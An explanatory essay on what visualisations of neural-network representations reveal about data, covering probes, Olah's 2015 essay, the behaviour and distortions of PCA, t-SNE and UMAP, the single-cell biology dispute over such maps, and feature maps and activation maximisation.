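# What visualising a neural network's representations reveals about its data

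## What is a representation, and why would a picture of one say anything about the data?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a translation, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs one number. Training sets the weights by running through many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, so that the outputs move closer to the correct ones. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Researchers display the numbers in these layers as maps, images and lists of examples, mostly to find out how a network works, though some also hope to learn about the images or sentences.

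### From one digit to a table

The usual teaching example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer stores it as a list of 784 brightness values. Suppose that one image shows a 3, and that the network has a single hidden layer of 100 units. Unit j has 784 weights of its own, one per pixel, and a constant called its bias. It computes the sum

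z_j = b_j + w_j,1 x_1 + w_j,2 x_2 + … + w_j,784 x_784

and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice in older networks is the sigmoid, a_j = 1/(1 + e^(−z_j)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The result, a_j, is the unit's activation for this image. All 100 units do the same with different weights, and the 3 that entered the layer as 784 numbers leaves it as 100. Such a list is a vector, and one can think of it as a point: two numbers fix a place on a sheet of paper, and 100 numbers fix a place in a space of 100 dimensions.

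Feeding in the other digits and stacking their vectors produces a table with one row per image and one column per unit. For all of MNIST, it has seven million entries. This table is the representation of the images at that layer. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues point out in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) that a layer's activations depend only on the learned weights and the previous layer's activations. Each layer therefore holds another description of the same input, and the raw pixels are the first.

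Similar rows in the table belong to images that the layer places close together, and similar columns belong to units that respond to the same images. Rauber and colleagues mapped both the images and the units. In a network trained on MNIST, the units that best distinguished 8s from other digits sat side by side on the map of units, whereas before training the best units for this were scattered.

People can't see 100 dimensions, so a plot has to reduce them to two. The two methods that recur are principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the plane along which they vary most, and t-SNE, which arranges them so that near neighbours stay near.

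### Three places a pattern can come from

If X is the set of inputs and f is the trained network up to the chosen layer, the representation is f(X). A drawing method g turns this into the picture g(f(X)). Any pattern in the picture comes from X, f, g, or some combination of them. For example, the 4s may lie next to the 9s because people write the two alike, so that pattern comes from X. Many points may pile up at zero because the network's units output zero for every negative sum, so that pattern comes from f. A gap may have appeared only when g reduced 100 dimensions to two.

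The data enter the formula twice. X is the data used to make the picture, and an earlier batch, usually from the same source, shaped the weights inside f during training, as did the correct answers for that batch. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, name three things that determine how the points of a representation are arranged: the structure of the inputs, the structure of the outputs the network is trained to produce, and the network's architecture. If a picture shows digits in ten neat groups, some of the neatness may therefore come from the ten labels.

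Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, invoke the data processing inequality: if C depends on A only through B, then C cannot carry more information about A than B does. A network's activations depend on a digit's label only through the pixels, so no layer of a given network can add information about the label that the pixels lacked. Similarly, if two images land on different points, their pixels must differ, so every separation in f(X) rests on some real difference in X. The reverse does not hold, since two different images can land on the same point. The distance between points can also misrepresent how much the images differ, because the weights can stretch a faint difference in the pixels into a wide gap or shrink an obvious one to nothing.

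A layer can contain less information than its input and still be easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed both as a picture and as the raw code of a computer file. The code contains more information than the printed picture, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the picture.

We can find out how much of a pattern comes from f by changing f while keeping X and g fixed. Rauber and colleagues made three t-SNE maps of 2,000 MNIST test images and measured what share of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map showed the same digit. The average share was 89.12% for the raw pixels, 83.78% for the last hidden layer of a network with random, untrained weights, and 98.36% for that layer after training. Most of the grouping in the trained network's map was therefore already present in the pixels and remained after four layers of random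 weights. Training raised the share to about nine percentage points above that of the raw pixels.

The same comparison gave a different result on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with cluttered backgrounds. An untrained network of the same type scored 20.94%, compared with about 10% if ten equally common digits were placed at random, and training raised the score to 67%. The grouping by digit in the trained network's SVHN map therefore comes mostly from training. A viewer who saw only the two trained networks' maps could not tell that the groups were present before training in just one of them. This is the reason to repeat an analysis on an untrained network, a check known as a random-network control.

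### Probes

A map can also hide something that the representation contains. A probe tests for it directly. It is a simple predictor, usually linear, that someone trains to read an input property (the digit shown, say, or the thickness of the pen stroke) from the activations. Alain and Bengio define theirs for a hidden layer k as

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b)

where h_k is the vector of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For ten digits and 100 units, W has 1,000 entries. Training adjusts W and b only, and leaves the network as it was. The two researchers compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

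Their results show the difference between having information and having it in a convenient form. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, and used each to identify the object in a photograph. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error fell at almost every step deeper into the network, reaching 31% at the last block of layers, even though by the inequality that block cannot hold more information about the object than the pixels do. A poor score therefore means that a weighted sum cannot recover the property, but the representation may still contain it.

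A good score also needs careful interpretation, because a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small MNIST network with untrained weights, the probes' error in reading the digit fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. Alain and Bengio warn that when a layer has very many units, a probe may overfit its training examples, and its score then means nothing.

### What "the data" can mean

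When people say that a picture taught them about the data, they may mean the dataset, the distribution or the phenomenon. The dataset is the examples at hand, which for MNIST are 70,000 scanned digits. The distribution is the source of those examples, including who wrote the digits and how the scans were cropped and scaled. The phenomenon is the part of the world that the examples are about, here the way people write digits. In *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Raghu and Schmidt (2020) hold that hidden representations can reveal important properties of the underlying data, but they observe that scientists usually also want to understand the mechanisms that produced the data.

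When Rauber and colleagues mapped the representations of networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, nearly every digit split into two clumps. They looked at the images behind the points and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one clump and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other, a difference anyone can check by eye. When they reduced the images to their edges, which removes this difference, the double clumps disappeared and accuracy on the test images rose by 3.96 percentage points in the simpler network and by 0.65 in the better one. Since the test images had played no part in training, the finding probably holds for other photographs collected in the same way. Estimating how many of the world's house numbers are dark on light would require knowing how the photographs came about.

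### Olah's essay of 2015

Chris Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations*, published in January 2015, is the best-known statement of the idea that pictures of representations are pictures of data. He did most of the work as an intern in Google's deep learning research group. Olah said that drawing hidden layers was already fairly common, but he wanted to take the practice seriously and use a series of examples to see where it led.

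He began with the digits, in a network with 100 sigmoid units like the one above. He drew two graphs of the images, each linking near neighbours, one from the raw pixels and one from the hidden layer. The digit classes were tangled in the pixel graph but much further apart in the hidden-layer graph, because the network had been trained to tell them apart. This mainly teaches us about the model, but it also shows something about the data, which is that a single layer of weighted sums and sigmoids is enough to pull the classes a good way apart. The classes were only relatively tangled in the pixel graph, though, since the digits grouped well in the pixel map of Rauber and colleagues.

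Networks trained on language tasks assign each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. On Olah's t-SNE map of these vectors, words for cities, foods and body parts gathered in separate regions. He also subtracted the vector for "woman" from that for "man" and looked for the words furthest along the resulting direction. With vectors computed from Wikipedia, military, leadership and sports words came out as masculine, and words for birth, romance and healthcare as feminine. He interpreted this as a reflection of culture, which is a claim about the phenomenon behind the texts, but added in a footnote that news articles or nineteenth-century novels would have given other lists. The lists therefore reveal something about the data, but they apply first of all to the texts used to compute the vectors.

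#### The map of Wikipedia

His showpiece was a map of English Wikipedia in which each point is an article. It uses paragraph vectors, which Le and Mikolov (2014) introduced in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*. Each text gets its own vector, which training adjusts until it helps predict the text's words. For a new text, one fits only the new vector and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The Wikipedia model used the simplest variant, which predicts an article's words regardless of their order. Dai, Olah and Le (2015) trained it on the main text of 4,490,000 articles in *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors*.

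Olah plotted a random subset of the articles and found that a large fraction fell into five broad regions, which were sports, music, films, species and science. Within these he found smaller regions, such as tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins. The size of the sports region surprised him, and he suggested that it was so large because individual athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments each get their own articles.

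Counts made without the map support him. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, ran a topic classifier over the roughly 5.8 million articles in English Wikipedia in 2019. It classified 1.4 million of them, close to a quarter, as sports. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words they share, and found two prominent sports topics and a large music topic in Wikipedia. It also found that fiction and film, and biological species, each made up a larger share of Wikipedia than of two collections of web pages.

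One difference between the map and the counts is biography. *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper, 2021) used the tags that Wikipedia's editors attach to articles. Biography was the most common topic, with 1,862,363 of the 5,970,598 tagged articles, but Olah did not list it among the map's regions. This is probably because an article about a footballer is full of football words, so a method that predicts words places it with the clubs and leagues. An article can be tagged as both biography and sport, but it has only one position on the map. The footballers are in the data either way, and they appear on the map as sport rather than as people because of f and g.

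The network itself may have contributed little to the result. Dai and colleagues tested paragraph vectors on 19,876 triplets of articles, in which two shared a Wikipedia category and the third did not, and checked whether the two lay closer together. Paragraph vectors were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for plain word counts, weighted so that rare words count for more. The gap was wider on 172 triplets that the researchers built by hand, at 93.0% against 86.0%. Word counts alone would apparently have recovered much of the grouping by category, so it is safer to attribute the map's broad regions to the articles. Viewers of the map learned about the dataset and hardly anything about the model. Olah attributed the amount of sport to editors' habit of writing a separate article for every season and stadium, so the map does not show that a quarter of human knowledge concerns sport.

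#### A translation model and two geometric shapes

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a system in which one network reads an English sentence word by word and condenses it into a vector of 8,000 numbers, from which another network produces the French. Olah used t-SNE to plot the vectors from the end of each English sentence and found the sentences grouped largely by their first word. Within the group that opened with a quotation mark, there were smaller groups for "I" and "We". Sentences with similar openings, such as "This" and "That", sometimes mixed.

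The prominence of the first word in the picture reflects the model, since the meaning of an English sentence doesn't lie mostly in its first word. Olah suggested two causes. The network is about to output the first French word at that point, so its representation may emphasise the information needed for that word. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, because the network can use the preceding word to help translate each later one.

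Sutskever and colleagues, who built the system, had published a picture that looked quite different. They used PCA on a set of example phrases and found that the phrases grouped by meaning. Word order affected the grouping, while changing active to passive had little effect. The two pictures need not conflict, because they differ in X and in g, and perhaps in f. Olah noted that the team later switched to feeding in the English sentences backwards, a change that raised their translations' score on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. Either picture alone would have been a poor guide to what the sentence vectors contain.

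For his last examples, Olah returned to MNIST and used PCA to draw the representations from very small layers. A layer of five sigmoid units gave a cloud of points shaped like the shadow of a cube. Sigmoid units mostly output values close to 0 or 1, so the points collect near the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube. He then tried rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Many points sat at the origin or along the axes, and the picture looked like spouts shooting out from the centre. He called such shapes geometric fingerprints. They come from the unit's formula, so the cube's corners don't represent 32 kinds of handwriting.

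The choice of unit can also change what the picture shows about the data. In networks with one hidden layer, Alleman and colleagues found that tanh units, which level off at both ends, tend to produce representations that follow the target outputs, while ReLUs keep more of the structure of the raw inputs. They attribute this to the ReLU's asymmetry: it is flat on one side and rises without limit on the other, which leads individual units to specialise in different regions of the input space. This suggests that ReLUs are better for discovering groups in the data that no label names.

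#### The telescope

Olah summed up his examples by comparing a network to a telescope. A telescope turns the night sky into something people can see, and a network turns data into a more accessible form. Watching how a telescope magnifies teaches us about the telescope and, more remarkably, about the stars. Pictures of representations, he wrote, teach us about networks and "just as much, perhaps more, about the data itself". He thought most of what they teach about networks comes from unexpected behaviour or from comparing representations, just as people notice a telescope's flaws when the lens is scratched or when they look through a better one. He drew one map on which every point was the representation of a whole network.

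In this comparison, the first-word groups and the cube are scratches on the lens, and the sports region of Wikipedia is a star. The comparison leaves out that training makes f from data, whereas a lens is not made from starlight.

Olah then went beyond the telescope comparison, in which a picture of a representation can teach its viewer about the data, and claimed that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". He supported this in a footnote with an argument about simpler models, which he said he did not mean as a proof, though he was serious about the view. He did not say which sense of "data" he meant. One footnote refers to the data the network was trained on, but the argument itself is about visual pattern recognition, which covers much more than any one collection of images.

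## What can a two-dimensional map of activations be trusted to show?

Olah's maps of digits, words and articles all use a drawing method, the g in g(f(X)), which always loses some information. On a sheet of paper, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while in 100 dimensions, 101 points can. A flat drawing of those 101 points has to put some pairs closer together than others, although no pair is closer in the data. The choice of method, often PCA, t-SNE or the more recent UMAP, affects what is lost.

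### PCA

PCA starts from the table of activations, with one row h_i for each of the n inputs. It subtracts the average row m and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ_i (h_i − m)(h_i − m)ᵀ

It then finds the vector u_1 of length one for which u_1ᵀ C u_1, the variance of the points along u_1, is largest. The second direction, u_2, has the greatest variance of all directions at right angles to u_1. Input i goes on the plot at the position

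( u_1 · (h_i − m), u_2 · (h_i − m) )

Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the units' activations, and anyone can look up the weights. The calculation has an exact solution, so running it twice gives the same plot, though it may be mirrored.

A PCA plot projects the activations straight onto a plane, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. If both axes use the same scale, two inputs far apart on the plot are at least that far apart in the representation. An empty gap on the plot is also a real gap in the dataset, though another sample might fill it. Two inputs close together on the plot may still be far apart in the dimensions that PCA left out.

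The share of variance that a two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out differs greatly between datasets. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compares six drawing methods on four datasets. The first two principal components held 49.1% of the variance in the gene activity of mouse brain cells, but only 5.8% in a set of human genomes. Some populations overlapped in the genome plot, although the third component would have separated them. The dataset most like a table of activations contained a language model's vectors for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia. Two components held 6.6% of its variance, and the PCA plot was a fuzzy cloud. On the same vectors, t-SNE and UMAP produced many clusters of paragraphs about recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. A PCA plot can therefore fail to show an input property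 that carries little variance.

### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It turns distances into probabilities of being neighbours and tries to reproduce those. If d_ij is the distance between inputs i and j in the representation, the probability of j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where k runs over all inputs except i. The width σ_i determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and each input has its own. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each input should have. The program then adjusts σ_i until the entropy of the probabilities around i, a measure of how evenly they are spread, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, the probabilities are as spread out as if 30 neighbours shared them equally. In crowded regions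 σ_i comes out small, and in sparse regions it comes out large.

Next, the program combines the two directions into p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n and defines a matching quantity for the map. With e_ij as the distance between the two points on paper, this is

q_ij = (1 + e_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_(k≠l) (1 + e_kl²)⁻¹

It then moves the points around in small steps to reduce the loss

L = Σ_(i≠j) p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

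If two near neighbours have p = 0.01 but sit far enough apart on the map that q = 0.001, the pair adds 0.023 to the loss. For two unrelated inputs, p is almost zero, so their term is almost zero whether they are 20 or 40 centimetres apart on the map. Unrelated inputs still push each other away, because the q values must add up to one, but the formula does little to fix how far. The loss also has many local minima, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

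### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from the assumption that the data lie evenly spread over a curved surface. Real data rarely do, so they give each point its own scale of distance, which makes the assumption hold approximately. The program finds the k nearest neighbours of each input i, where the user chooses k, and notes the distance ρ_i to the closest one. Each neighbour j then gets the weight

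w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

with σ_i set so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With 16 neighbours, they add up to 4. The closest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program merges the two directions by the rule w_ij = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) · w(j→i), so that two weights of 0.5 give a link of 0.75.

On the map, the closeness of two points is v_ij = 1 / (1 + a e_ij^(2b)). The constants a and b follow from a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly the points can pack. The program reduces the cross-entropy

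Σ [ w_ij log(w_ij / v_ij) + (1 − w_ij) log((1 − w_ij) / (1 − v_ij)) ]

The first part pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, the program estimates the push from a random sample of points.

De Bodt and colleagues explain that the pull is stronger in UMAP than in t-SNE, which makes UMAP's clusters more compact. The white space around a UMAP cluster is therefore partly due to the formula and to min-dist, which McInnes and colleagues call "an essentially aesthetic parameter". The choice of k, the number of neighbours, has a larger effect. McInnes and colleagues applied UMAP to points scattered at random throughout a cube, where there are no groups, and with few neighbours UMAP turned chance unevenness in the sample into visible structure.

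### Reading neighbours, distances, sizes, gaps and axes

| On the plot | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two points close together | They may be far apart in the dimensions left out | They probably come from the same region of the representation, but are often not each other's nearest neighbours |
| A long distance | The true distance is at least as long | It says little about the true distance |
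| The size of a cluster | Its spread along the two plotted directions | It says little about spread, because both methods even out density |
| An empty gap | A real gap in this dataset | It may be a wide gap, a faint difference or a break in something continuous |
| The axes | Weighted sums of units, each with a known share of the variance | No meaning, since rotating the map leaves the loss unchanged |

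The entry on cluster size follows from the individual widths σ_i. If one group is ten times as spread out as another, its widths are ten times as large, and dividing by them cancels the difference. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, showed this with two round groups of 500 points, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. UMAP drew them at similar sizes. The data had only two dimensions, so a plain scatter plot would have shown the difference. A cluster's area probably reflects the number of points in it better than their variety, which fits the large sports region on Olah's map of Wikipedia.

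Gaps between clusters can mislead even when the groups are real. De Bodt and colleagues point out that in the genome data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. They also mapped cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue sampled over about four months of development. The cells form a continuous sequence in time, but UMAP and especially t-SNE drew separate clusters. Two methods built to follow continuous change, PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps, showed the sequence. A researcher who maps a network's activations usually doesn't know beforehand whether to expect separate clusters or a continuous sequence.

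### Why t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Suppose that input i has two possible neighbours, A at a squared distance of 1 and B at a squared distance of 4, and that σ_i = 1. The two exponentials are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so A gets a probability of 0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135) = 0.818 and B gets 0.182. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies both exponentials by exp(−50), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. However, B was originally twice as far away as A (2 against 1), and it is now only 1.5% further away (10.20 against 10.05). Because t-SNE builds its map from these probabilities, the same maps are possible in both cases.

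In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove the general case with the same cancellation. They use the same σ_i before and after the change, which is valid because the probabilities agree for every width. Their entropies therefore agree too, so the search for a given perplexity ends at the same width.

The proof also requires a set of points whose squared distances have all grown by the same amount. Giving every point an extra axis of its own and moving the point √50 along it produces such a set. Any two points then differ by √50 on two of the new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Bergam and colleagues show that n − 1 dimensions are always enough for n points.

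The silhouette score measures how well clusters separate. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when clusters barely separate. Two groups with distances of 1 within them and 2 between them score 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to 0.015.

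Researchers have proved that for any dataset with a given silhouette score, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose score is ε times as large and which has exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity, including every arrangement at which the program could settle. So even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to zero. The researchers built such a counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The two maps were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the constructed dataset were much more weakly separated.

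The order of the distances is the same in both datasets, so each cell keeps the same nearest neighbour. The blood-cell groups still exist in the impostor, and the map exaggerates only how distinct they are. When all distances are nearly equal, however, the groups on a map may not exist in the data at all, because t-SNE then magnifies tiny differences, including accidental ones. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the distances by no more than about 1%, and got very different maps depending on the changes. Many high-dimensional datasets have distances that are close to equal.

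The same cancellation can also be useful. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, much as the extra axes do. Bergam and colleagues generated two groups of points in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, the distances became more alike, but the maps still showed the two real groups. A viewer with only the map cannot tell whether t-SNE has removed noise or inflated a trivial difference.

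Many people reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. A constant added to the squared distances then no longer cancels exactly, though Bergam and colleagues still found similar maps for data with very different cluster strengths. The constant does not cancel exactly in UMAP either, because UMAP subtracts ρ_i from the unsquared distances. UMAP's map of the impostor blood cells placed the clusters differently but otherwise looked much like the map of the real ones.

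### Outliers, and a point in the middle

A t-SNE map is a poor tool for finding outliers, which are often the inputs a researcher most wants to find. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty strip between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that on a t-SNE map of many points this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however remote the outlier is in the original data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

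The formula for p(j|i) causes this. The probabilities around each input add up to one, so even a very remote input is assigned neighbours, and the loss pulls it towards them. In a test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of which were fraudulent and stood apart from the rest, PCA kept most of the 50 separate, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters, as might be expected, since it always gives the closest neighbour a weight of 1.

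Clusters can also vanish from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map barely changed. When many points lie at a squared distance of 1 from one another, each lies at a squared distance of only about 0.5 from their average. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and took up much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours.

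The attack also worked on 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points of this kind halved the silhouette score of the five news topics on the map, although the articles' vectors had not changed. Adding 1,100 remote outliers did no such damage. The 220 points were placed deliberately to damage the map, so the result doesn't show how often this happens by accident. It does mean that a t-SNE map without clusters is weak evidence that the representation has none.

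### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about these maps at length. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many thousands of cells, which gives a table much like a table of activations, and they routinely plot it with t-SNE or UMAP. The 2019 tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* warned that t-SNE may exaggerate the differences between groups of cells, but recommended UMAP for general exploration.

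Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that t-SNE and UMAP do more harm than good in exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the full gene data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map correlated with those in the full data at 0.4 or less.

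One case compares cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb. Researchers often use a two-dimensional map to judge whether cells from two such sources mix. When the data were scaled one way, the cells mixed well in the full data but less well on the map. With another scaling, the two sources were separate in the full data but mixed on the map. A map can therefore understate or overstate how well cells mix.

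Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on two measures, one of the distances between cell types and one of the spread within them. Chari and Pachter concluded that the shapes on the usual maps are arbitrary too.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and groups. Predicting a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map was more than 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% accurate with PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15% and 40% of cells' ten true nearest neighbours among the ten nearest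 on the map, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%.

This answers the elephant argument. It also explains how both sides can be right about neighbours. Most of the points around a cell on the map are not its nearest neighbours in the data, but nearly all of them are cells of the same type. Likewise, a map of activations can support claims about groups of inputs even when it cannot support claims about a particular pair. Rauber and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks by counting neighbours that show the same digit, a measure that relies on what t-SNE preserves best.

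One weakness of the reply is that the cell types came from clustering the same data. Clustering and mapping programs often start from the same graph of nearest neighbours, as Chari and Pachter noted, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells of known types and reached the same conclusions. However, they addressed only the elephant example, not the results on mixing or on the choice of settings.

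Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full gene data. They think this suggests that distances in thousands of dimensions are a poor standard, which a map need not preserve. Given the theorem on cluster strength, the maps seem to exaggerate the clusters. The disagreement is about whether the part of the distance that all pairs share is noise, and answering that requires knowing how the measurements arose. Both sides agree that maps distort distances and that nobody should run further calculations on the two plotted coordinates. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which a researcher must then test in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and McInnes, developers and long-time users of these methods, take the same position.

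### What to ask for besides the map

A single t-SNE or UMAP plot is one of many possible results, so a reader should ask to see several, with different random seeds and a range of perplexities or neighbour counts. When Chari and Pachter plotted the mouse embryo data with 5 neighbours and with 50, groups of cells that seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions appeared in one plot but not the other. Comparing plots can reveal this kind of instability but not exaggerated separation, because the constant cancels at every perplexity and an impostor dataset would look well separated with any seed.

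Checking a map's distances and neighbourhoods requires measuring the original activation vectors. If a map shows two clusters, comparing the typical distance within each to the typical distance between them in the original space shows whether the difference is a factor of two or 1.5%. It is equally easy to compute the share of each point's true neighbours that are still its neighbours on the map. Averages over the whole map can hide the places where it fails, so Sankaran and colleagues have published software that measures the distortion around each point. It draws every point as an ellipse, which is large where the map has stretched distances and elongated where it has stretched them more in one direction than another. In their example with two round groups, the ellipses were larger in the group that UMAP had inflated. The software also marks neighbourhoods that the map has split into separate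 pieces. On a UMAP map of blood cells, its output suggested that two subsets of one cell type had collapsed into a single cluster.

Groups of activations should also come from the original space. Activation atlases, which visualise image classifiers, average the activation vectors in each small patch of a t-SNE or UMAP map. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object in *TopoAct* that vectors in the same patch may not be close in the original space, so the average may mix unrelated things. They instead sort the vectors by length into overlapping ranges, cluster the vectors in each range by distance in the original space, and link clusters that share members. The resulting graph can show branches and loops that a map may hide, though it too depends on settings, such as the number of ranges and how much they overlap.

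Finally, someone should examine the inputs behind the points. De Bodt and colleagues report that maps have led researchers to duplicated samples, wrong labels and, in a collection of abstracts, clusters of retracted papers. A person can confirm each of these findings by checking the items themselves, even if the map distorted the distances. t-SNE and UMAP tend to hide outliers, so the inputs examined should include those furthest from their nearest neighbour in the original space, even if the map places them in the middle of a cluster.

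## Do feature maps and images of single units show the network or the pictures it was given?

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots show each input as a single point, which hides what individual units do. To study one unit, researchers display where in an image it responds, synthesise an image that activates it strongly, or search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most.

### Feature maps

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, all over an image. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image, moving the filter one pixel at a time. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map.

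For example, we can apply the filter (−1, 1) to the row of pixels 0 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. At the first position, the filter covers two black pixels, and the sum is −1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. At the third position, it covers a black pixel and a white one, and the sum is 1. The complete feature map is 0 0 1 0 0. The filter responds to a step from dark to light, and the map marks where this row has one.

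The same filter gives only zeros on a row of six black pixels. A feature map therefore shows where one image contains what the filter responds to. An empty map may mean that the image lacks it or that the filter responds to hardly anything, and one image isn't enough to tell which.

The map also loses information about the image. The rows 0 0 0 0.5 0.5 0.5 and 0.5 0.5 0.5 1 1 1 both give 0 0 0.5 0 0, although the second is brighter throughout. A step from light to dark gives −1, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the step doesn't appear in the map.

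Running one filter over many images shows what the filter responds to, while the maps from many filters can be used together to see what a single image contains. Comparing maps across a whole dataset can also reveal something about the dataset. If the filter above responded at the same spot in a thousand photographs, the likely cause would be a printed border or a camera mark that they all share.

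An untrained filter also produces a recognisable picture. With the random weights (0.6, −0.2), the row 0 0 0 1 1 1 becomes 0 0 −0.2 0.4 0.4, and the dark and light halves are still visible. On a photograph, the map of a random filter is a sum of slightly shifted copies of the photograph, each multiplied by one weight, so it usually looks like a blurred or embossed version. The outline of a dog in a feature map is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about dogs. The outline comes from the photograph, and the map preserves it because the filter moves across the photograph in order.

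Filters in deeper layers run over the previous layer's feature maps instead of the pixels, so their weights don't directly show what they respond to. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) say that a statement like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to experts. They attached a synthetic picture to each unit that responded to a photograph, so viewers could see, for example, that a detector for floppy ears had fired.

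### Synthesising an image for a unit

Feature visualisation produces such pictures. It treats the unit's activation a(x) as a quantity to maximise over all possible images x. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which is to start from some image, often random noise, and repeat the step

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

where η sets the step size. The derivative gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the activation. The network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. No dataset enters at this stage, so in g(f(X)) there is no X, and the data can affect the picture only through the training that shaped f.

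On its own, this procedure tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns that people can't interpret. The small filter shows why. Suppose each of six pixels must be 0 or 1, and the aim is to maximise the sum of the filter's feature map after a ReLU. The row 0 0 0 1 1 1 has one step from dark to light and scores 1, while the row 0 1 0 1 0 1 has three and scores 3, the maximum. The highest-scoring picture for an edge detector is therefore a set of stripes one pixel wide, even if no photograph contained them.

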